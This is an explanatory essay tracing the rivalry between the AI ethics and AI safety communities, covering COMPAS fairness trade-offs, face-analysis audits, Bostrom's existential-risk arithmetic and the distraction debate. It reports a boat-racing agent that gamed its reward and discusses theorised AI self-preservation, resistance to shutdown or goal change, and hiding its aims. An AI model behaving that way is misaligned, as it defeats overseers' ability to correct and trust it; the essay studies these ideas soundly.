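# AI ethics and AI safety: who takes part in the debate over AI harms and whose concerns are heard

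## Two communities and their origins, 2000–2018

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. The AI ethics community studies machine learning systems already in use, and the bias, surveillance and labour abuse that some of them involve. The AI safety community formed around the fear that AI far more capable than any yet built could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Both groups want AI to serve society, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought their names were synonyms until 2022, when he took leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A few months later he told an audience in Austin that the two communities "despise each other", as Häggström recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

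The two communities disagree about which harms deserve funding, laws and news coverage first, and about who has the standing to decide. A typical research problem from each side makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### A risk score and a boat race

COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to estimate, on a scale from one to ten, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a test of the tool. Its reporters had obtained the scores of over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, arrested during 2013 and 2014, and had looked up which of them faced new charges within two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported that predictions of reoffending were correct about equally often, 63 percent of the time for Black defendants and 59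 percent for white defendants. But among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants, according to the ProPublica figures in ORCAA's *ProPublica report* (2016), a summary by an algorithm-auditing consultancy. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who later reoffended, was more common among white defendants.

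The makers of COMPAS answered that a high score meant the same thing for either race, since similar shares of high scorers went on to reoffend. Both sides had their sums right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova worked out why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), and a made-up case shows the mechanism. Take two groups of 1,000 people. In the first, 500 will reoffend; in the second, 300. Suppose that in each group the tool catches 70 percent of the future reoffenders, and that 70 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it then flags 500 people, 350 of them correctly. The other 150 come from the 500 who will stay out of trouble, so 30 percent of the harmless people get a high score. In the second group it flags 300 people, 210 of them correctly, and the 90 mistakes fall on 700 harmless people, which is 13 percent. The general relation is:

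false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. In Broward County, p was about 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for white defendants. If v is the same for two groups but p differs, either the false positive rate or m must also differ. Better programming can't remove this conflict unless it produces a tool that makes no mistakes, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality a court should want.

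Chouldechova added that the harm depends on how the scores are used, since unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment where judges punish high scorers more severely. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) points to another discrepancy in the same data that had drawn less notice. COMPAS labelled a larger share of Black defendants high-risk than went on to reoffend, and a smaller share of white defendants than went on to do so. New charges are also a doubtful measure of reoffending, because they show that police made an arrest, and police do not watch all neighbourhoods equally closely.

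The safety community's typical problem looks frivolous by comparison. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more of a numerical reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with winning the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

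Nobody was harmed, and the bug would have been easy to fix. Clark and Amodei cared about it because designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. A researcher who expects much more powerful agents sees the lagoon incident as a small, real example of a large future problem. A researcher who studies courts may wonder why anyone would spend a career on it. The first researcher may in turn be puzzled by work on COMPAS, a simple scoring formula that nobody expects to outwit its operators.

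### Existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism

Three ideas from outside computer science help explain why some people did choose that career. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, so an action's effects on them can account for most of its value, and that extinction would prevent all of those future lives. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and estimates of expected benefit (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability) to choose how to do good. By this calculation, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh a large, certain benefit to people living today. Effective altruism became a main source of money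 and recruits for AI safety.

A person can worry that AI could cause human extinction without relying on this philosophy. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes mostly with the safety side, still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public. He finds it simpler to tell people that AI might kill them and their families within years.

### AI safety from 2000 to the first research agendas

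*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces this fear to early cybernetics and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines coming to dominate people. A few years later, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion," in which a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build one more capable than itself.

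The first organisation devoted to AI safety was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's own history gives its original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that such a machine would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to give it them, and the institute turned to that problem. Researchers later named it alignment, meaning getting a system to act according to the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) gives a slightly different account, in which Yudkowsky wanted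 safe AI from the start and it is unclear when he stopped trying to hasten its development.

From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI. The community blog LessWrong grew out of these posts, and its readers, often called rationalists, became the first sizeable audience for the subject.

Research on existential risk gained an academic base in 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million from a donor named Martin. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes the gift as the largest the university had then received, and repeats the institute's legend that Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk at a donors' dinner. The institute later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so philosophers studying human extinction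 worked alongside the organisers of the new charitable movement.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments of those years and relied mainly on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on work by Steve Omohundro, holds that almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist changes to its goal. In Bostrom's example, a machine that has to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone who interferes. Having it make exactly a million paperclips and then shut down may not help, because it can never be certain of its count and so has reason to keep counting with all the equipment it can get. Together with the expectation that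 AI will improve in a sudden leap, leaving a single machine able to overpower everyone, these claims imply that carelessness would probably lead to catastrophe.

Critics have challenged each step of the argument. Burden and colleagues cite an objection to its form from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most possible combinations of open and shut windows on an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because engineers select for it. Likewise, people may not build machines that grab resources, even if most conceivable machines would. Burden and colleagues accept this but still find the danger plausible, partly because a system might learn to hide its aims faster than people learn to notice them. They also observe that the argument assumes a machine that consistently maximises some quantity, which human beings, the most general intelligence known, plainly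 do not do.

*Superintelligence* drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and within months of its publication the subject had funding. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity then less than a year old, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan for a long weekend. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had just bought, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Saturday afternoon covered jobs and the economy, Sunday covered human-level AI and the intelligence explosion, and Monday covered law and ethics. Bostrom, Musk and Yudkowsky were all on the Sunday programme.

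The meeting produced an open letter, which more than 8,000 people signed, and a list of research topics. The list, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), covers both short-term and long-term concerns. The short-term topics include unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons, the liability of car makers, and the risk that automation could widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender. The long-term topics concern how to verify and control machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark make a modest case for studying them. They argue that few researchers could be sure such machines were impossible, since Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and that a household insures against fire without expecting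 one. An outsider who read the document in 2015 would not have guessed that its two halves belonged to rival communities. But none of the short-term topics, which range from basic income to the definition of an autonomous weapon, deals with biased decisions by algorithms.

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, as Galef announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, added $1,186,000, and 37 research groups had shared about $7 million by July, Fortune (2015) reported.

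The technical work of these years moved from philosophy towards engineering. MIRI's researchers worked on mathematical puzzles, such as how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. A machine that gains too little from being off will resist, while one that gains too much will provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If it is exactly indifferent, it has reason to gamble and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly. Nate Soares and colleagues described this problem in January 2015 at a workshop titled Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, as people still used the labels loosely. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast such worries as ordinary machine learning research, using a cleaning robot as its example.

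Most machine learning researchers paid little attention to these concerns. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a researcher who joined the field during the rise of deep learning, describes how colleagues dismissed Russell's warnings because they associated him with "good old fashioned AI", the approaches that had gone out of favour before deep learning succeeded. They did not consider him an expert, despite his famous textbook and his chair at Berkeley.

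### AI ethics from a workshop to two conferences

AI ethics has no founding institute. Scholars had written about bias in computer systems since the 1990s, and in 2013 Latanya Sweeney of Harvard found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. People studying such questions worked in law schools, sociology departments and computer science laboratories, with little to connect them. In December 2014 Solon Barocas, a scholar of technology and society, and Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at NIPS, the field's main conference, in Montreal. The Puerto Rico meeting opened three weeks later, and neither Barocas nor Hardt is named under its group photograph.

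The workshop became an annual event, and ProPublica's investigation gave the workshop's participants a public controversy, a real data set and a theorem to prove. Fairness, which a programmer might have thought vague, now had definitions that could contradict each other.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, did something similar for face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and labelled each face by skin type. The programs were right about 88 to 94 percent of the time overall, but they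 misclassified from about 21 to almost 35 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Looking only at the average, or at gender and skin colour separately, would have hidden the size of the failure. The audit required no access to the companies' code and no theory of where AI was heading, and other researchers could copy the method.

Buolamwini and Gebru presented "Gender Shades" in New York in February 2018, at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, later called FAccT. The conference had grown out of the workshops and became the main meeting place of the AI ethics community. Earlier that month, the two main American societies for AI and computing had held the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. AIES brought the ethics and safety communities together more than FAccT did. Two of its four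 programme chairs, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi and the philosopher Huw Price, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, and Price had co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### Why they grew apart

By 2018, each community had its own meetings, heroes and exemplary results. The most likely explanation for the distance between them starts with where their members came from. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the social study of how research and machines come about). They trace AI safety to mid-century problems in control theory, and its current members largely to a network of people who share the motive of reducing existential risk. Members of the two groups had often never dealt with each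 other.

The two communities also published in different places. Safety researchers argued on LessWrong, in reports from their own institutes and in books for a general audience, where a good idea could spread in a day without peer review. An academic sociologist would rarely have come across this work, and might not have recognised a blog post as scholarship. Ethics researchers published in conference proceedings and law reviews, and some of their best-known evidence came from journalists.

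The deeper disagreement is over what counts as evidence. *Gender Shades* and the COMPAS study report error rates of products on sale, while *Superintelligence* reasons from premises about rational agents to conclusions about a machine that did not exist. To researchers trained in auditing, that looks like speculation with a moral claim attached. Safety researchers reply that nobody can collect data on human extinction in time to use it, so they have to rely on argument and small demonstrations such as the boat race. Each position is sensible for the harm its holders have in mind. Requiring the proof expected of a court's risk score would rule out almost any warning about a technology before it arrives, but accepting every such warning would give readers little help in telling good ones from bad. Bristow and colleagues trace the whole conflict partly to how likely each side thinks it is that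 AI will slip out of control. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress would make uncontrollable agents possible, while ethics researchers generally put the probability near zero for the foreseeable future.

Even if the two communities agreed on how likely each harm was, they would weigh harms differently. Safety research mainly reflects utilitarian values, which favour protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. AI ethics is closer to egalitarian or prioritarian values, which give extra weight to the worst off, so its researchers tend to ask whom a system harms. Wang observes that this question can seem irrelevant to someone worried about a threat to everyone. Häggström suggests that many ethicists are so used to seeing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups that they struggle to grasp a danger that would affect everyone alike.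 He calls this speculation, and he is himself a party to the dispute. One could also speculate that people whom no court or employer has ever scored unfairly may find it easy to rank such harms low.

Different ideas of good manners made matters worse. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, includes an anecdote about safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people there why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Rationalists consider such blunt questioning polite, but the people at the conferences felt interrogated.

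### Where the picture of two camps fails

Bristow and colleagues describe the two sides only to challenge that description. The labels "ethics" and "safety" are misleading, because longtermism is itself an ethical position and an arrest based on a faulty face match is a safety problem. "Near-term" suggests that people who work on discrimination are short-sighted, though discrimination will persist for a long time. Some researchers expect the danger described as "long-term" within a decade, so that label no longer fits either.

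The larger problem is that a person's view on whether AI will soon do most paid work does not determine their view on whether companies profit from talk of extinction, or on whether developers should release their models for anyone to download. Many people give a mixed set of answers. Views were mixed in this way among the people on the Puerto Rico list and among the organisers of AIES. Members of both communities also agree on a good deal, including that technology companies neglect their responsibilities and that governments need to regulate them.

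Many participants belong to neither community. Bristow and colleagues name security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, investors and people in the "majority world" outside the rich countries, along with accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Häggström treats accelerationism as a third camp alongside ethics and safety, and finds that people have proposed every alliance of two against one. At a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against two people who believe AI poses an existential risk. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists. Some critics in the ethics community instead group safety researchers with accelerationists, as two branches of one movement that hopes for superintelligence.

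Bristow and colleagues argue from examples. They knew of no comprehensive map of opinion on AI, and they withheld some of their references to protect individuals and to keep attention on the whole conflict rather than on single incidents. Their cases establish that people with mixed or no affiliation exist, but a count would be needed to show how many there are and whether they have much influence.

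Taking part in the debate is different from being amplified. People take part when they publish, attend, advise or sign. They are amplified when press coverage, reposts, grants or a seat at a summit carry their concern further than they could alone. The organisers in Puerto Rico kept journalists out, yet within three weeks Musk's gift had brought their programme coverage in *Wired*, *Mashable* and *TechCrunch*. Scholars of algorithmic bias had taken part for years before ProPublica's reporters gave the subject a national audience. Russell had every formal qualification for the debate about AI, and deep learning researchers still ignored him. Co-authorship studies can measure participation and tallies of newspaper stories measure amplification, so a community that is large by the first measure may be nearly invisible by the second.

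## The arguments over which harms come first, 2016–2022

In 2016 members of the two communities began to argue in print about whose problem should come first. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, wrote in the *New York Times* that fears of superintelligence were "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In September the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worrying did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone use Etzioni's article as an example of people talking past each other in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They think the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and how much anyone could usefully do about it so early.

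Most of these exchanges skipped a premise or two, so it helps to write the arguments out.

### Bostrom's calculation

The most ambitious case for putting existential risk first dates from 2013. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, discusses every threat of that kind, with machine intelligence as one among several. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A human life usually has positive value, and two similar lives have twice the value of one.
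2. A life counts the same whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person exists yet.
3. If humanity avoids catastrophe, an enormous number of people may live in the future.
4. People today can lower the chance of catastrophe, at least slightly.

Conclusion: lowering that chance does more good than almost anything else they could do.

To put a number on the third premise, Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that gives:

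10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8. The expected gain is:

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

By this reckoning, a tiny improvement in humanity's chances is worth as much as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom considers the estimate conservative. If people settle other planets and future minds run on computers, he puts the potential at 10^52 lives or more. Even if that figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, he calculates, reducing the risk by 10^-20 would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His figures actually multiply to 10^30. The conclusion is the same despite an error of a factor of ten billion, which shows how little intuition helps in checking numbers this large.

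A thought experiment that Bostrom borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the moral idea behind the sum. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second also prevents everything humanity might have gone on to do.

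Bostrom turns the argument into a rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends. But he warns that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and he includes a graph of world population on which the two world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible. A career spent on wrongs done to one minority in one county would probably rank low under this rule.

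### Objections to the calculation

One objection is to the tiny probabilities. Anyone who accepts every such multiplication will give up any certain good for a small enough chance of a large enough prize, a willingness that philosophers call fanaticism. Bostrom himself had illustrated the problem in a 2009 dialogue, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a vast reward. A natural remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold, but that could mean ignoring small contributions that add up. If a million people each remove one millionth of one percentage point of risk, together they remove a whole percentage point, which few people would call negligible.

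A harder objection is that the estimates are not based on data. Bostrom reports that people who had studied the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent, figures that he says rely heavily on subjective judgment. He replies that ignorance is no reason for calm, since a cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a lion lives there. He adds that when an analysis gives a minuscule probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a mistake may be much larger. This is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but it does little to support the fourth premise, because nobody can observe whether a grant has lowered the risk by 10^-8, and a well-meant project might just as easily raise it by more than that.

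Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, along with speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Their search covered only articles in two academic databases, so it left out the blogs and books where much of the safety debate took place. It also included papers about machines that become aware of their own mortality, an idea that Bostrom's argument doesn't need. Their finding is therefore a better guide to the academic journals than to the strongest work on either side.

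In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. The series begins with cumulative risk. The 10^16 lives will exist only if humanity survives ten million centuries in a row. Suppose that the risk this century is 20 percent, the top of the range Bostrom reports, and that it stays at that level in every later century. A civilisation that survives this century can then expect about four more. With a billion people alive at a time, surviving this century secures about five billion lives, so cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 is worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

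The larger figure holds only if the danger is high now and later falls almost to zero. Many longtermists believe this, for instance because they expect a civilisation spread over several planets to be very hard to destroy. They may be right, but this is an additional claim about the distant future, and a critic who doubts it can accept all of Bostrom's ethics and still reject his total.

Other critics reject the ethics of the second premise, which gives a person who may never exist the same claim on us as a person who is ill or in prison today. Prunkl and Whittlestone list this among the deeper disagreements in the field, since some people think we have a special duty to those already alive. Bostrom, by contrast, suggests that one could argue that saving a billion lives would matter less for the people saved than for its indirect effect, good or bad, on total existential risk.

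### The same conclusion without future generations

A person can drop the second premise and still put AI risk near the top of the list. Suppose that there is a 1 percent chance that AI will kills everyone within the lifetime of people now living. There are about 8 billion of them:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

That is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. The figure excludes people not yet born and minds in computers, and governments and insurers routinely deal with probabilities like 1 percent.

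If future generations are left out, however, Bostrom's reduction of 10^-8 saves only 80 expected lives among 8 billion people, too few to justify a large effort. Safety work has to reduce the danger by an appreciable amount. Removing a tenth of the 1 percent risk would save 8 million expected lives, which would still compare well with most charitable projects. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion gets 8 expected deaths and can justifiably turn to other problems. The dispute then depends on two factual questions to which moral philosophy has little to add, how likely the catastrophe is and whether present research can prevent it.

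Häggström breaks the argument about likelihood into three claims that critics can attack separately: a machine far better than people at the skills needed to take control of the world is possible, it can be built fairly soon, and it is liable to put other goals ahead of human welfare unless its designers take care. He supports the first claim by arguing that evolution produced the human brain through crude local search, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design. He supports the second with a 2020 analysis by Ajeya Cotra, whose median estimate put transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 many forecasts had shrunk to less than ten years. But even Cotra's 2020 estimate fell within the expected lifetime of most people then alive, so safety advocates could have relied on the 80 million all along.

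Many of them preferred to talk about the long future, or mixed the two arguments. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers service with roots in effective altruism, proposes that civilisation should put survival first, because survivors can still solve their other problems. Someone who cares only about people alive today could agree with that, but it is less persuasive to someone whose own problems others have long postponed.

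### The case for present-day harms

The AI ethics community had no single paper comparable to Bostrom's, but its members relied on three arguments, from certainty, justice and tractability. All three appear in some form in a short *Nature* article that Crawford and Calo (2016) published that October, after helping to organise a series of White House workshops on AI.

The argument from certainty holds that limited resources should go to harms that we know are happening before harms that may never happen. Crawford and Calo describe "heat maps" that Chicago used to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the maps made the police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime. Another program predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients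 with asthma home, although asthma put them at high risk. The program had learned from the records of people who had needed further care, and patients with asthma seldom appeared in those records because the hospital had always moved them straight to intensive care.

People don't need a theory of superintelligence to see what went wrong in that hospital, but they can be certain that a harm exists without knowing how large it is. Crawford and Calo themselves complained that there were no agreed methods for assessing the sustained effects of AI systems on human populations. The argument is a reason to favor known harms in the comparison, but a large enough danger could still outweigh them.

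The argument from justice is that if society should help the worst off first, AI harms to them have a strong claim to priority. Crawford and Calo cite evidence that the drawbacks of some AI systems fall disproportionately on people already disadvantaged by race, gender or income. They point out that wealthy investors have a right to understand the financial decisions made on their behalf, while people on low incomes often never learn why a lender turned them down. They also ask whether police forces, which use prediction on the public, use it to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

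A safety researcher can answer that extinction would kill the worst off along with everyone else, so concern for them is also a reason to prevent it. But this reply overlooks what is owed to people who have already been wronged. A court that jails people on the strength of a faulty score owes them a remedy, and a larger threat to other people does not reduce that obligation. Justice in this sense determines what the court and its supplier must do, but it gives much less guidance on how a donor who has harmed nobody should divide her money.

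The argument from tractability is that people can act on present-day harms. An auditor can test a product, publish the error rates and check a year later whether they have fallen. By contrast, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested in 2015 that nobody could yet work productively on the problem of hostile superintelligence. He said he didn't worry about it for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet set foot.

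Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is weaker than it looks, because settlers would have generations of warning, while the safety community fears a change that might leave no time to prepare. Researchers could also experiment on small examples such as OpenAI's boat race. Some present-day harms are hard to repair, too. Chouldechova's result about COMPAS shows that some forms of fairness conflict whatever the programmer does. Still, in 2016 an audit could change a product that people were using, while nobody could show that a paper on superintelligence had made anyone safer. I think tractability was the best of the three arguments for that period, though its strength depends on how far away the danger is.

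### The distraction argument

Crawford and Calo opened their article with the charge that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems. This became the most familiar criticism of the safety community, and *Nature* repeated it in a 2023 editorial. Someone can think bias is more urgent than extinction and still be glad that others study extinction. The distraction charge adds the claim that their work takes attention, money or political effort away from other work, and each version of that claim needs different evidence.

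Crawford and Calo were mainly concerned with attention. They wrote that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate about AI's social effects, meaning both superintelligence and the "trolley problem", in which a driverless car must choose whom to kill. They thought the trolley problem drew interest away from questions such as whether to invest in public transport instead of driverless cars. They offered no count of articles or speeches to support their claim about public debate.

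Whether one topic crowds out another depends on whether the total attention is fixed, as Häggström explains. Suppose the public gives 100 units of attention to AI's dangers, split equally between ethics and safety. If the total can't grow and safety's part rises to 70, ethics is left with 30. But if alarm about extinction raises the total to 160 and safety takes 100, ethics gets 60, which is more attention than before but a smaller share. An ethicist who complains of being drowned out and a safety researcher who says everyone has gained would then both have the facts right. Researchers only began testing for crowding out experimentally in 2023.

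The version about money depends on what donors would otherwise have done. A government agency with a fixed budget for AI research may have to choose between a project on bias and a project on control, but a philanthropist who cares only about human extinction would more likely have funded work on pandemics than on AI ethics. Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying AI's social effects, but did not ask anyone to cut another field's grants.

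If the distraction argument is right anywhere, I expect it to be right about political effort, which is harder to expand than attention or a philanthropist's budget. A legislature can pass only so many bills in a session, and its members have limited time for technical subjects. A company might also welcome rules for machines that don't exist while opposing rules for the products it sells.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out formally. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

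- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation.
- Companies frame public discussion around the future.
- Politicians aim their legislative proposals at future AI.

A further premise is that if these effects occur, talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether that talk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present problems.

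They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the increase more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

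The veto is weaker evidence than Swoboda and colleagues suppose. It shows which bill the governor preferred, but not how much effort legislators, lobbyists and campaigners had already spent on the other one. Most of the examples also come from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show whether Crawford and Calo were right in 2016. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about present harms might work on removing bias and toxic language from training data, which someone worried about AI takeover might consider useless.

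Häggström also noticed that the charge of distraction is mostly made by ethicists against safety researchers. He had expected to find safety researchers telling ethicists to step aside, but found little beyond an occasional snide remark. A less flattering explanation than good manners is that anyone who accepts Bostrom's calculation already ranks other causes far below existential risk, and so has no need to ask their supporters to be quiet.

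### Whether engineers can use ethics research

Safety researchers and engineers also complained that ethics research often criticises whole social systems, and that its recommendations can be hard to turn into changes to a model or its training. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "scoping argument". An engineer may fully agree that a system should be more just or more inclusive, but not know what to change to make it so.

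The complaint fits some of the literature. Crawford and Calo recommend a "social-systems analysis" of all the possible effects of AI systems on all parties, at every stage from conception to regulation. No team could finish such an analysis, and they don't say when to stop. But the complaint does not fit *Gender Shades*, which gave three companies exact error rates for their products, or the work on COMPAS, which produced definitions of fairness that a programmer can implement in an afternoon.

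Some of the proposals were not meant for engineers. Crawford and Calo observe that methods for building values into technology often assume that the system will be built. Such methods are less useful for deciding whether to build it at all, or whether it is too unreliable for a hospital or a courtroom. A court can readily follow a recommendation not to use a system in sentencing, but the same recommendation gives a machine learning team little to work with. Roytburg and Miller likewise describe an ethics tradition that goes beyond technical fixes to include regulation, institutional oversight and the participation of affected people in design.

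Safety research has trouble with vague goals too. "Human values" is no easier to program than "justice", and researchers who use benchmarks to measure alignment have to treat test scores as a proxy for it. Roytburg and Miller mention that critics call some of this "safetywashing".

### Attempts at reconciliation

Some researchers thought the contest was a mistake. In the same month as Crawford and Calo's article, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people need not choose between near-term and long-term dangers, because some actions would address both. He developed the idea in a journal article, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). There he calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposes to distinguish instead between "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is interesting,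 and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists would both be societalists, and would share the job of persuading everyone else.

Baum suggests that they work together to change the social norms of AI research so that more researchers care about the effects of their work, support technical research that makes both current and future systems safer, and support policies that address both. This is sensible advice for a field with plenty of room to grow, but it is less useful to a foundation that can fund only one of two good applications.

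Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, similarly argued that people were wrong to see the two sets of issues as disconnected, and that researchers on each side had good reason to take the other's work seriously. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, borrowed from legal theory the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is right. For example, an ethicist and a safety researcher might both want independent audits of powerful models, one to find discrimination and the other to find signs of deception.

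Prunkl and Whittlestone went further and questioned the labels. They showed that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for several different things, sometimes within a single definition. One author had defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
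- **Impacts:** whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether researchers consider harms of every size or give priority to the very largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be high on one and low on another. A few examples show how much the old labels hide:

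| Problem | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased risk score in court | Current | Immediate | Well documented | Severe for the people scored |
| Data collection that wears away privacy | Current | Decades | Partly understood | Whole societies |
| Drug-design software that someone uses to invent poisons | Current | Possible at any time | Shown in research | Possibly mass deaths |
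| A superintelligence with the wrong goal | Far more advanced | Permanent | Speculative | Possibly extinction |

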